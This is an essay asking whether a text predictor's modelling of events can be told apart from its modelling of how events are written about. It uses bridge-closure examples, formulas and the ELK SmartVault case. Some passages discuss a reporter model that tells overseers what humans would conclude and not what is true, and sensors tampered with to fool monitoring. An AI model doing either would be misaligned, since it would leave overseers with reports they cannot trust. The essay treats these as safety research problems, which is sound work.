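# Whether the distinction between modeling the world and modeling its record is well defined for text predictors

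## What a text predictor predicts, and three ways the distinction could be well defined

A text predictor is a computer model that has learned from a large body of writing to give probabilities for the next piece of a text. Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, first on prediction alone, in a stage called pretraining, and then to act as assistants. Much of the writing is about events, such as an election or the closing of a bridge. We could say that the model has learned to model the events, or that it has learned to model how people write about them. Writers, editors and websites are part of the world too, and it isn't obvious that any fact could decide between the two descriptions, though discussions of AI safety often treat them as rival claims.

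### Predicting the next token

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could follow. After "The bridge closed on", a good predictor puts much of its probability on the days of the week and almost none on "purple". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next in the document.

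One token at a time sounds like a narrow task, but the probabilities multiply up to a probability for the whole document:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=q(x_1)\,q(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots q(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens and $q$ is the model. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) spells out that next-token probabilities and whole-document probabilities determine each other, so a model of one is a model of the other. The same paper shows what training pushes towards. Let $p$ be the distribution from which the training documents come, and let $L(q)$ be the loss, the average penalty per token for giving low probability to what came next. Then

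$$n\,L(q)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The term $H(p)$ is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that no model can reduce. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's, and it is zero only when the two match. Neither term compares the model with the events the text describes. If a bridge closed on a Tuesday but a reporter wrote "Wednesday", the target for that document is "Wednesday".

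OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that pretraining attaches no "true/false" labels to statements and that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. The paper behind it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), describes the training corpus as inevitably containing errors and half-truths, and the optimal pretrained model as the one that matches the training distribution. A perfect text predictor would therefore reproduce the corpus's errors about as often as they occur there.

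Kalai and colleagues mainly study a different source of falsehood. They show that a model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An invented birthday is a prediction error, but the reporter's "Wednesday" is part of the target, so a better predictor reproduces it more faithfully.

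Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates, from figures OpenAI published with that essay, that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own program code. The trend therefore shows that the models fit a body of text more closely, which doesn't by itself establish what they have learned about anything outside the text.

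### The diamond and the camera

The standard illustration of the gap between predicting a record and predicting a fact uses camera footage, not text. It comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. The report describes a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery guard a diamond. An AI system runs the machinery. Its core component is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose footage they would approve of.

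A camera could show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is still there, because a thief swapped in a fake, or because someone tampered with the camera. The predictor is right to output the same picture in each case, since its task was to predict the picture. We therefore can't use its output to predict whether the diamond is in the vault. Many independent sensors would make deception harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend them, but they don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all at once.

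They are interested in the predictor's internal computation. If the predictor correctly predicts the footage that follows an elaborate act of tampering, that computation presumably represents the tampering somewhere. They assume a predictor that works as a Bayesian network, a web of variables linked by probabilities, in which one variable might stand for whether the diamond is in the room. They ask whether an added component, a "reporter", could be trained to answer questions about such variables. Two different reporters would do well in training: one that translates the predictor's variables into an answer, and one that works out what a human would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every training case that the humans judge correctly, and where the humans err, training favours the one that copies the error. The "Wednesday" example poses the same problem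 in text, since a model that tracks events and a model that tracks what people write about them will mostly predict the same words.

### The camera for text

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) applied the picture to language models. They define a camera as "an operation that maps from the world to some data distribution". For a language model, the camera is everything between the world and the training corpus. Some events leave data on the internet, which developers then scrape, filter and cut into tokens. "Recorder" is a plainer word for the same thing, if taken to include the witnesses, writers and editors as well as the websites and scraping software.

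The vault footage never shows the wall that holds the camera. The corpus also lacks anything that nobody wrote down or that a filter removed, and Hubinger and colleagues stress that no prompt can recover what had no route into the training data. The one difference they see between the two settings is that footage is in chronological order, while a corpus mixes documents of all dates, so the date of collection becomes one more hidden quantity for the model to estimate. They don't think this changes anything fundamental.

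Hubinger and colleagues' diagram of a language model contains hidden states for parts of the world, a model of how the world affects the internet, and a model of how someone scrapes the internet. Outside the safety literature, *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) gives a very similar picture, in which a random observation process produces tokens from the hidden states of an environment, so text is indirect evidence about those states. It adds that ordinary language modelling mostly learns relations among the tokens themselves, whereas learning a world model means learning how the tokens correspond to the states. Both accounts separate the world from the process that records it from the start. That may be right, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor must model each of the two, but the diagram alone doesn't establish that the distinction is real.

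The distinction matters in practice because people control a text predictor through text. The model predicts what tends to follow the prompt in the corpus, so a prompt can condition it on what someone wrote but never directly on what happened. Hubinger and colleagues mark this limit with the term "observation conditional". They give an example from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), it generated a reply that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same heading, it generated the start of a report that was supposed to present a full solution. Nothing in that output shows whether it is the model's best attempt at solving the problem. (The model had also had training beyond pure prediction, which makes the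 example somewhat less clear.) Tagging each training document with its date and web address would help, but a tag is also a record, and people can fake or mislabel it. Anyone who hopes to get trustworthy research or warnings of danger from such a model faces the vault problem again, because text from a credible source can still be false.

### A bridge closes on Tuesday

Suppose a road bridge closes on a Tuesday. A news agency sends out a wire story, and three local papers use it to report the closure. The contractor who repairs the bridge sends the council an invoice, and the bus company changes its timetable because its buses can no longer cross. All six documents end up on websites and then in a training corpus. The predictor trains only on the documents, so any information it gets about the bridge comes through them.

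Suppose the agency named the wrong bridge, and the one that closed was another with a similar name. The wire story and the three reports could still appear, word for word, but the invoice would not, and the bus company would have had no reason to change its timetable. The three reports are therefore weaker evidence than three independent reports would be, because they all depend on the wire story, while the invoice and the timetable don't depend on the agency. A predictor could predict the reports fairly well using only the rule that local papers repeat wire stories. To predict the invoice too, it might do better with an internal representation of the closure itself, or a further rule about which documents tend to appear together might be enough.

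### What "well defined" could mean

Asking whether the distinction between modelling events and modelling the record is well defined raises at least three questions, about the world, the text and the model.

In the vault example, there seems to be a fact in the world about where the event ends and the recording begins. Christiano and colleagues regard it as an objective and fairly straightforward matter whether a camera shows what is really happening in the room, and the camera is a separate object from the diamond. The line is harder to draw for the bridge. It may have closed when a worker dragged a barrier across the road, or an hour earlier, when a council officer signed the closure order, which is itself a text. The bus timetable both records that the buses have stopped crossing and directs drivers to another route. If nothing settles where to draw the line, the claim that a model represents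 the closure rather than the reporting of it has no definite content yet.

Even a sharp boundary in the world might be impossible to recover from the text. Outside the model, the loss depends only on the distribution of text, which consists of the probabilities of all the documents and combinations of documents that could turn up. Suppose that reports of bridge closures appear at a steady rate. Bridges might close often while the agency misses many of the closures, or they might close rarely while the agency occasionally reports one that never happened. Statisticians would call the closure a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain the data. It is identifiable if no account with a different value fits the distribution of the data equally well. For the text, the question is whether its distribution determines a single split into events and reporting.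 If two splits fit equally well, they also give the same loss, and more documents of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Documents like the invoice may rule out some splits, but finding out how many requires a calculation.

Finally, the distinction could be well defined inside the trained network, if the network holds separate variables for the event and for the reporting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that next-token prediction over sufficiently diverse data may implicitly teach a model about actions and their consequences, but predictions alone are poor evidence of how a network arrives at them. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the vault report, gives the example of a story character who answers a factual question wrongly. The model may write the same wrong answer because it lacks the right one, or because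 it has the right one and treats the character as ignorant or lying.

To tell such cases apart, researchers look at a network's activations, the numbers its internal units take on as it processes a text. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some property from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found signals of factual accuracy in activations. Such a signal would not be enough to show that the network has separate variables for the event and the report, because true statements may differ from false ones in other ways, such as who tends to make them.

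There may also be no single variable to find. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) considers a diamond in a vault with several sensors that normally agree. A predictor might first compute whether the diamond is still there and then derive each sensor reading from that result, so that we could look for the shared step. The paper cautions that this depends on how the predictor represents the diamond, and that the shared step might not exist. Similarly, in the bridge example, a network might predict all six documents well using many partial rules, with nothing in it that represents the closure.

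An answer to one of these questions doesn't carry over to the others. The diamond is either in the vault or not, but footage from one camera may never reveal which. A distribution of text might determine the distinction even if a network of limited size fails to learn it. And a network might have separate variables for closures and reports even though the text doesn't require them, because training has to settle on one of several equally good fits. In a similar case, Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that have identical loss as long as the humans make no mistakes, and they say it isn't obvious which one training would find. The remedies also differ. If the text leaves the distinction undetermined, other kinds of data might settle it, such as readings from a traffic sensor on the bridge. But if the world contains no such distinction, no data will supply one, and a probe for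 "the event itself" has nothing definite to detect.

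## The case that events and reports stay distinct

The argument that events and reports stay distinct starts from the fact that events cause reports, and editing a report later does not change the event. Suppose a bridge closed on Tuesday, and an agency wrote a wire story because of it. If someone later edits the archived story to say "Wednesday", the bridge still closed on Tuesday. But if the bridge had stayed open, there would have been no wire story, repair invoice or new bus timetable. This asymmetry holds even though writers are part of the world too.

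Some texts cause events. When a council officer signs an order and a bridge closes as a result, the order is a cause of the closure and the wire story about it is an effect. So we can't tell whether something is a cause or an effect just from its being a text, but each particular text still has a place in the causal order.

A predictor can infer causes from their effects. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, learning that we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow strongly suggests that the treasure was there yesterday, although tomorrow's digging can't have put it there. Similarly, a prompt reporting that a bridge is closed should make a good predictor expect other signs of the closure, although typing the prompt doesn't close the bridge.

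### Writing the structure as a formula

The causal picture has a standard mathematical form:

$$P(\text{text})=\sum_{w}P(w)\,P(\text{text}\mid w)$$

Here $w$ ranges over possible states of the world, such as "the bridge closed on Tuesday" and "the bridge stayed open". The first factor, $P(w)$, is the probability of each state before we consider any text. The second, $P(\text{text}\mid w)$, is the probability that the recorder, meaning everything from witnesses to scraping software, produces this text if the world is in that state. The sum covers every state that could have led to the text, including those in which the text is false.

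Suppose a bridge closes on 10% of days. An agency reports 90% of the closures, and on 1% of the other days it reports a closure by mistake. The probability of a report on any given day is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099, and about 91% of the reports are true. If the council strengthens the bridge so that it closes on 5% of days, only the closure rate, $P(w)$, changes. If instead the agency lays off reporters and catches 45% of closures, only its reporting habits, $P(\text{text}\mid w)$, change. Reports fall by almost the same amount in both cases, to about 5.5% and 5.4% of days, even though the causes differ. A predictor that stored the two factors separately could adjust one without relearning the other.

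Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, use a formula of the same form, but their $w$ stands for what a writer believes, and $P(w)$ is the probability that a contributor to the corpus has those beliefs. They prove, for example, that if writers picked sentences at random from those they believe, one could tell from a perfect language model's probabilities which sentences entail which others. Sentence $x$ entails sentence $y$ exactly when a writer who has just written $x$ is as likely to continue with $y$ as to repeat $x$. They point out that this assumption requires writers to believe what they write but not to be right about it. The theorem would therefore also hold for a corpus in which every writer was mistaken about the bridge.

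To bring the event back in, we can add a step for the writer's beliefs, $b$:

$$P(\text{text})=\sum_{w}P(w)\sum_{b}P(b\mid w)\,P(\text{text}\mid b)$$

This version leaves out editors and scrapers, and it assumes that the event affects the text only through what the writer believes. If a predictor had complete information about a reporter's beliefs, information about when the bridge closed would not help it predict the reporter's next word. But predictors lack that information, and they have to predict many writers. The contractor and the bus company agree about the closure because the same closure caused their beliefs. Representing the closure once might take less capacity than representing each writer's belief and all the correlations between those beliefs.

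I think this is a good argument that representing events would help a predictor. It doesn't show that a predictor must represent them, because a network could compute the left-hand side of the formula without computing any of the terms on the right. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) calls language models a degenerate special case of world models, in which the states are just sequences of tokens. Such a model would have no variable for the bridge.

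### Authors and their surroundings

Hubinger and colleagues argue that, at a high level of capability, it seems essential and not just helpful for a language model to understand both the author of a text and the rest of the world. They consider the alternative hypothesis that a model simulates a single actor at a time, such as the author of the current text, and so has to capture the complexities of one person but not those of the town where that person lives. They find this implausible, at least for larger models, because human behavior isn't well defined without an environment. A reporter's vocabulary and temperament, for example, don't determine whether this week's article is about a bridge, a flood or a school play, because that depends on what happened in town.

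Hubinger and colleagues make a similar argument about the camera. Any part of the world could later influence what the camera records, so a good predictor needs some model of what lies outside the frame. One of their safety proposals shows how much a text record could differ from the world. Developers might remove all AI-written documents from the corpus, in the hope that the model would never predict an AI author. People would still write about AI systems, so the model would have to treat those systems as existing in the world while giving no probability to documents written by them. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a single AI-written document left in the corpus would contradict the rule, and nobody understands exactly how models learn the details of data collection.

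They also concede that simulating more of the world brings diminishing returns in prediction. They therefore expect a model to represent a writer's immediate environment in more detail than distant parts of the world with weaker causal connections to the writer.

The relevant distance is from the writer, who may be far from the event. A reporter who rewrites a wire story never goes near the bridge. The reporter's immediate environment is a newsroom, a deadline and the wire story, and a model could represent these well while barely representing the bridge. For a driver who posts about being turned back at the barrier, the closure is part of the immediate environment. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect capable models to represent something beyond the author, but how much of the event they represent will depend on who tends to write about it.

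### Experimental results and prime numbers

Another argument for modelling events is that some text depends on facts its writer didn't choose. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The compiler could easily choose the primes first and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes, which is very hard for large numbers. Even complete knowledge of the compiler's personality wouldn't make up for being unable to factor.

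Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers, and news stories about what happened on a particular day. Suppose a chemist reports that a reaction yielded 60%. A model that has learned how chemists write can predict that a percentage is coming. Predicting which percentage is easier if the model has also learned how reactions of that kind turn out. If the model spreads its probability evenly over ten values, its loss on the correct one is $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits. If some grasp of chemistry narrows the ten values to two equally likely ones, the loss falls to 1 bit.

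Knowledge of the record could reduce the loss too. Suppose journals rarely publish low yields, and this rules out five of the ten values. The loss then falls to about 2.3 bits without any knowledge of chemistry. The best predictor would use both kinds of knowledge, and it would need to keep them separate, since the yields chemists get and the yields journals print have different distributions. I find this a more convincing case for the distinction than the prime numbers, because a list of primes could be perfectly accurate, and then nothing would separate the arithmetic from the record of it.

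Yudkowsky's distinction between imitating human error and predicting it supports the same conclusion. He compares the predictor to an actress who plays you well enough to make your mistakes without being as error-prone as you are. Knowing both the real day and a reporter's habits would help a predictor foresee that the reporter will write "Wednesday" about a Tuesday closure. Without that knowledge, it can still give "Wednesday" a modest probability and incur the loss when it is wrong.

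The post uses a line from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, that learning to predict text is learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever similarly said that to predict the next token well is to understand the reality that led to it. But the examples Sutskever then gave were people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. The causal process behind a news story includes the reporter as well as the bridge, so we can't tell from the claim how a model should divide its effort between them.

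Yudkowsky's examples show that the prediction task keeps rewarding further ability, but not that a given network acquires it. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he explains that he was answering people who thought that training on human text could not produce abilities beyond those of the humans who wrote it. To answer them, he only needs to show that the task rewards such abilities. He didn't expect GPT to predict the list correctly for primes of any significant size, which means that a model can keep failing at part of its task and incur the loss.

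Yudkowsky gives a strong argument that good enough prediction of results and news would require modelling what produced them, but he leaves open how good any particular model is. One reader objected that there was no reason to think these architectures could ever predict that well. Another allowed that we can predict things without simulating them, but added that the more a prediction has to reveal about its subject, the more the predictor's internals must resemble a simulation of it. I think a later reviewer was right that Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what GPTs are, whereas his argument concerns the task they train on. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise warns that putting too much weight on next-token prediction confuses different levels of description.

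### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

We can see what a network learns if we invent the authors of its training text. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagined an encyclopedia about a toy universe, written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists propositions that the author believes.

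Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, and used them to train a small LSTM language model, an older kind of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. No article was labeled with its author. When Andreas sampled new articles from the trained model, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. Although the corpus as a whole was contradictory, the model usually kept to one author's beliefs within an article.

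Andreas then trained a linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token of each article, which identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. That may be close to the best possible score. Suppose each proposition is a single token, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An O-type author's first five propositions will then all come from the same set in about one article in 16, and even an ideal reader would mistake that author for an A-type or a B-type. Since O-type authors write a third of the articles, the ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

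The representation also affected what the model wrote. Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, and the output was A-type 89% of the time and O-type otherwise.

This experiment comes closer than the other arguments to showing that a predictor must represent a hidden variable. In this corpus the author's type determines which propositions can follow, so a model can't predict well unless it keeps track of the type in some form. But the hidden variable is a fact about the author. Andreas generated the articles without regard to which propositions are true, so the corpus would be the same whether we declared all the A-type beliefs true or all of them false. Andreas accordingly says that we shouldn't expect a model trained on writers with incompatible beliefs to have, as a whole, a belief about any proposition. The beliefs belong to the individual authors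 that it models in context.

For real text, Andreas proposes a longer chain. People have beliefs about the state of the world and desires about how it should be. From these they form an intention to communicate something, which leads to an utterance. The language model trains only on the utterances. Events affect the start of the chain through the observations that shape people's beliefs, and $P(b\mid w)$ represents this step in the formula above.

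Andreas also reviews a 2021 experiment, done with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye, that gets closer to events. They gave pretrained language models text adventures and simple laboratory protocols, and used linear probes to read the state of objects from the activations, with up to 97% accuracy. The probes worked even for states that the text implied without mentioning. When they edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is good evidence that a text predictor can represent the things a text is about and use that representation. But none of the texts misdescribed the beaker, so the experiment can't distinguish between what is in the beaker and what the text implies is in it.

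### Fixed cameras and general inductors

Even a model that represents events has to get from them to tokens, and it could do so in more than one way. Hubinger and colleagues contrast two kinds of predictor. One has a fixed, physical camera. It predicts the output of a particular process in the world, for example whatever appeared on certain websites from 2015 to 2022. It may be unsure about some details, such as when the scraping stopped, but it considers only physical recording processes. The other is a general inductor, which treats the source of its data as one more unknown. It considers many possible sources, potentially every procedure that a computer could carry out, and weighs them by how well they have predicted the data so far:

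$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{data})=\sum_{c}P(c\mid\text{data})\,P(\text{next}\mid c,\text{data})$$

Each $c$ is a possible source, the first factor is its current weight, and the second is the prediction it makes.

Two predictors could make the same predictions throughout training and still differ on an unusual prompt if they have different models of the "camera" that records the world as their data. Suppose the prompt is a news report, dated 2050, that a bridge has closed. If the camera stops at 2022, the most likely explanation is that somebody wrote the report before then as fiction and the bridge didn't close. If the camera extends to websites that don't exist yet, the report may be genuine. A general inductor would weigh both possibilities along with stranger ones, such as its data coming from a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues worry about simulations in particular, because whoever ran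 one could alter the simulated world at will, and the model might start predicting those alterations.

Hubinger and colleagues tried something like this on text-davinci-002, a model from the GPT-3.5 family, by asking it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, as it might if it modeled a camera with a cut-off. But the pattern was erratic, and the model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the United States holds none, and one about snow in New York dated to July. So the model responded to the date without checking whether the event could have happened then. Hubinger and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, and the model is now very old.

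They don't claim to know which kind of predictor training produces. In their view, a model must use one of many possible mappings from its beliefs about the world to the output of its camera. They suspect that the general inductor is the simplest, since a fixed camera requires the model to store extra information about which sources to rule out. They expect that theoretical analysis can't reveal which mapping a model uses, and that only interpretability research, which studies a network's internal workings, can. Andreas similarly warns that training often produces wrong values for hidden variables such as an author's intentions, partly because the data may not single out the right ones. He suggests that labelling even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

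Developers could also try to build the separation in. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a separate camera model that takes information about the world from the main predictor and outputs the text the recorder would produce. The main predictor would then need to learn a simpler camera of its own. But developers would still have to get the camera model to learn the right mapping. Hubinger and colleagues offer only a tentative idea for this, which is to favour fast computations in training to make it harder for the camera model to become a general inductor itself.

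## The case that writers are part of the world, so the distinction collapses

If developers trained a separate camera model, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, it would model reporters, editors, servers and scraping software, all of which are part of the world. A skeptic could conclude that modelling the record is modelling one more part of the world, so the distinction collapses. Three arguments lead towards this conclusion, and each needs a different answer.

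### Writing is an event too

The simplest argument is that writing, editing and publishing are themselves events. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle starts from the principle that we live in one world, and rejects the view that culture is a separate reality alongside the physical and the mental. On that principle, a model of how a newsroom works models part of the world, just as a model of how girders crack does.

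Writers are part of the world, so a model of the record is not a model of symbols alone. A predictor that anticipates how local papers will shorten a wire story has captured something about people at work. But it could be good on newsrooms and poor on bridges. It might predict the headline, the length of the story and the quote from a council spokesperson, and still do no better than chance at predicting which of two bridges will close after a week of heavy rain. The argument that the distinction collapses seems to work only because "the world" means everything in the premise, but in the conclusion it means the things the text describes, such as the bridges.

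A better version of the argument is that newsrooms carry information about bridges, so learning about the writers is a way of learning about the events. Hubinger and colleagues give a supporting example. Suppose a model is given text saying that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he moved back home to family. But Hubinger grew up in the Bay Area, and a model with that information might infer an earthquake instead. Better knowledge of a person can therefore change what a model infers about events. The inference still requires knowledge of both the person and the world, because Hubinger's biography doesn't include how often earthquakes happen.

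### Where the recorder begins

A more serious argument is that, although parts of the world can differ, there is no natural place to divide an event from its record. When the bridge closes, a witness calls a reporter, an editor changes the draft, a website publishes the story and a scraper saves the page. The editor checks the draft and treats the published story as the record, but the developers who run the scraper treat the published page as the thing recorded and the saved file as the record. Any step in this chain could therefore count as the start of the recorder.

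Latour (1999), in *Pandora's Hope*, makes a case of this kind by following a scientific expedition to Boa Vista, in the Brazilian Amazon. The scientists wanted to know whether the forest was advancing on the savanna or retreating from it. A soil scientist named René cut a lump of earth from a hole and put it in a numbered cardboard cube, one of many in a portable wooden frame. He matched the soil's colour to a code on a standard chart. He and a colleague wetted and kneaded some soil, argued about whether it was sandy clay or clayey sand, and wrote a short agreed description in a notebook. The scientists drew the arrangement of cubes as a diagram on graph paper, which became a figure in a report.

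Latour looks for the point where things end and signs begin, and finds such a gap at every step. Each stage is a sign for the one before it and a thing for the one after it. He remarks that by the time the scientists put the soil into words, they have already crossed the boundary between world and discourse "a good ten times", and that the step into words has no special status.

The mathematics doesn't favour any link either. Let $x_0$ be the state of the bridge, $x_n$ the text in the corpus, and $x_1$ to $x_{n-1}$ the links between them. Then for any link $k$,

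$$P(x_n)=\sum_{x_k}P(x_k)\,P(x_n\mid x_k)$$

We can call any $x_k$ the event and everything after it the recorder, and the choice of $k$ doesn't change the probability of the text. The agency described earlier misses some closures and reports a few that never happened. If the event is the closure, about 9% of its reports are false. But if the agency always publishes what its reporter believes, we can instead treat the reporter's belief as the event. On 9.9% of days the reporter believes that the bridge has closed, and every report records that belief correctly. The corpus is the same under both descriptions, but the share of false reports is about 9% under the first and zero under the second.

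The reply to this argument is that the question we ask determines which link in the chain counts as the event. If we ask whether the bridge closed, the event is the closure. If a historian of journalism asks what the reporter believed, the event is the belief, and recording starts after it. Each question has an exact answer, and nobody's preferences can change the 9% to zero. Speed also depends on what it is measured against, and it is still well defined. A passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track.

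On this reply, the skeptic is partly right. The claim that a model "models the world and not the record" is neither true nor false until someone names the event. A whole corpus also can't be divided once into events and records, because the wire story is a record for a question about the bridge and an event for a question about the agency. We probably can't expect to find a single boundary inside a network with "the world" on one side.

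The skeptic's argument doesn't collapse the distinction, because "did the bridge close?" and "did the reporter believe that it closed?" can have different answers. In the example, they differ on about 2% of all days. A driver who wants to cross the river needs the answer to the first question.

Latour's account of the expedition also fits this reply. He thinks the chain of stages connects the report to the forest because people can go back along it. The notebook lets the scientists trace a data point to a particular hole and depth, and René keeps the cubes of soil in case he ever doubts the article. Another scientist, Heloísa, twice checks the labels on the bags of soil, which makes sense only if a label could be wrong about where the soil came from. A text predictor in pretraining receives only the last stage of such a chain, so it can compare documents with each other but can't go back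 and check them against the soil samples.

### Text that makes itself true

The remaining argument is about texts that cannot be wrong about an event because producing the text is the event. A closure order may lead someone to drag a barrier across the road, but the bridge is legally closed as soon as an officer with the right authority signs the order.

In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) introduced the term "performative" for an utterance that does something instead of describing it. His examples include naming a ship while smashing a bottle against it, leaving a watch to a brother in a will, and betting sixpence that it will rain. Austin holds that such utterances are neither true nor false, though they can fail. The act is void when its conditions aren't met, as when a passer-by tries to name the ship or nobody accepts the bet.

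Some documents contain both kinds of text. Lawyers distinguish the operative clauses of a deed, which carry out the transaction, from the recitals, which only describe the circumstances. Austin also mentions having heard that American courts admit a report of a performative utterance as evidence because it reports something a person did, whereas a report of what a person merely said would be hearsay.

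The same words can describe what happens or direct it. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, Searle borrows G. E. M. Anscombe's example of a man who goes shopping with a list that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread". A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, so the two lists end up the same. If the man bought pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can fix his mistake by changing the word on his list, but the man can't fix his own mistake that way. Searle calls this a difference in the direction of fit between words and world. Similarly, a council order and a traffic warden's log might both contain the sentence "Bridge closed to vehicles from Tuesday". If vehicles were still crossing until Wednesday, the log is wrong about the traffic, but the order isn't a mistaken description of anything.

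Searle puts utterances such as "I appoint you chairman" and "War is hereby declared" in a class called declarations. They have both directions of fit, because a successful declaration makes the world match its words. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle argues that representations with this structure create and maintain all institutional facts, including those about money, property, government and marriage. Most money exists physically only in bank records, so when a bank changes the record, the amount of money changes too. In a case like this, modelling the record amounts to modelling the fact.

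Fiction is another such case, though for a different reason. Austin sets jokes and poems aside because their words don't count as serious promises or bets. But if a novelist writes that a bridge in an invented town closed on a Tuesday, the sentence can't be wrong about the bridge, because the bridge exists only in the novel.

The argument is limited because a text that creates one fact often also makes a claim that it doesn't make true. Searle's examples are an umpire and a judge. If an umpire calls a runner out and the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of baseball, whether or not a fielder made the tag. A guilty verdict makes a defendant legally guilty but can't make it true that they committed the crime. Umpires and judges can therefore lie in their rulings, whereas Searle thinks that someone can't lie in declaring war.

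| A claim that a text can make true | A nearby claim that it leaves alone |
|---|---|
| The bridge is legally closed | No vehicle crossed it on Tuesday |
| The runner is out | A fielder tagged the runner off base |
| The defendant is guilty in law | The defendant committed the crime |
| The account holds 500 euros | Somebody paid in 500 euros |
| In the novel, the bridge closes on a Tuesday | The novelist based the scene on a real closure |

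Most writing about the claims on the left is ordinary reporting too. A newspaper article about a new chairman doesn't appoint anyone, and it can name the wrong person. Even a copy of the closure order in a training corpus is only evidence that an officer signed the original. The copy might be a forgery, the officer might have lacked the authority, or the council might have withdrawn the order the next day.

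Institutions also depend on facts that they can't make true by declaring them. Flynn, in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, argues that institutional facts often rest on shared factual beliefs that justify them, as well as on declarations. For example, a council closes a bridge because its engineers believe that a girder has cracked, but the order doesn't affect whether the girder is cracked. A review of Searle's work in The New York Review of Books similarly distinguishes institutions, which exist by human stipulation, from mountains, trees, toes and quarks, which don't. So some text, such as the closure order, does make itself true, but that can't show that the distinction collapses for the girder or the traffic.

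### Language models as collective world models

In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose that language encodes a model of the world that a whole society has built, and that a language model learns an approximation of it. If so, the record is more than a set of separate reports, and a predictor that models it well would also learn what the society has worked out about the world.

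They distinguish two meanings of "world model". A Type 1 model is the internal model that a person or robot builds through its own senses and actions. A Type 2 model is an objective, structured body of knowledge about the world, independent of anyone's experience. A language model has no body and no access to the world, so it is hard to see how it could acquire either kind. They answer that language combines countless Type 1 models into a structure that looks objective, which they call pseudo-objective. They say that a language model does not model the world directly.

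The formal version has $K$ agents, who are the members of the society. Agent $k$ takes actions $a_k$, makes observations $x_k$ and has an internal representation $z_k$. All the agents share a message $m$, which stands for language. The whole system is

$$p(m,\{z_k\},\{x_k\}\mid\{a_k\})=p(m)\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(z_k\mid m,a_k)\,p(x_k\mid z_k,a_k)$$

For example, $m$ might be "the bridge is closed". Given that message, a driver, a bus controller and an engineer each have a representation of the situation that predicts certain observations, such as a barrier for the driver, late buses for the controller and a crack for the engineer. This formula goes from words to experience, whereas in the earlier formula events produce text. In practice the agents go from experience to words. Each forms a representation from their own observations, and together they settle on a message that fits the representations.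 Taniguchi and colleagues call this process collective predictive coding, after the theory that an individual brain works by reducing errors in its predictions of what it will sense.

The group as a whole minimizes a quantity called the collective free energy:

$$F=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(m\mid\{z_k\})\,\|\,p(m)\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{E}_q[-\log p(x_k\mid z_k,a_k)]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_k\mid x_k,a_k)\,\|\,p(z_k\mid m,a_k)\big)\Big)$$

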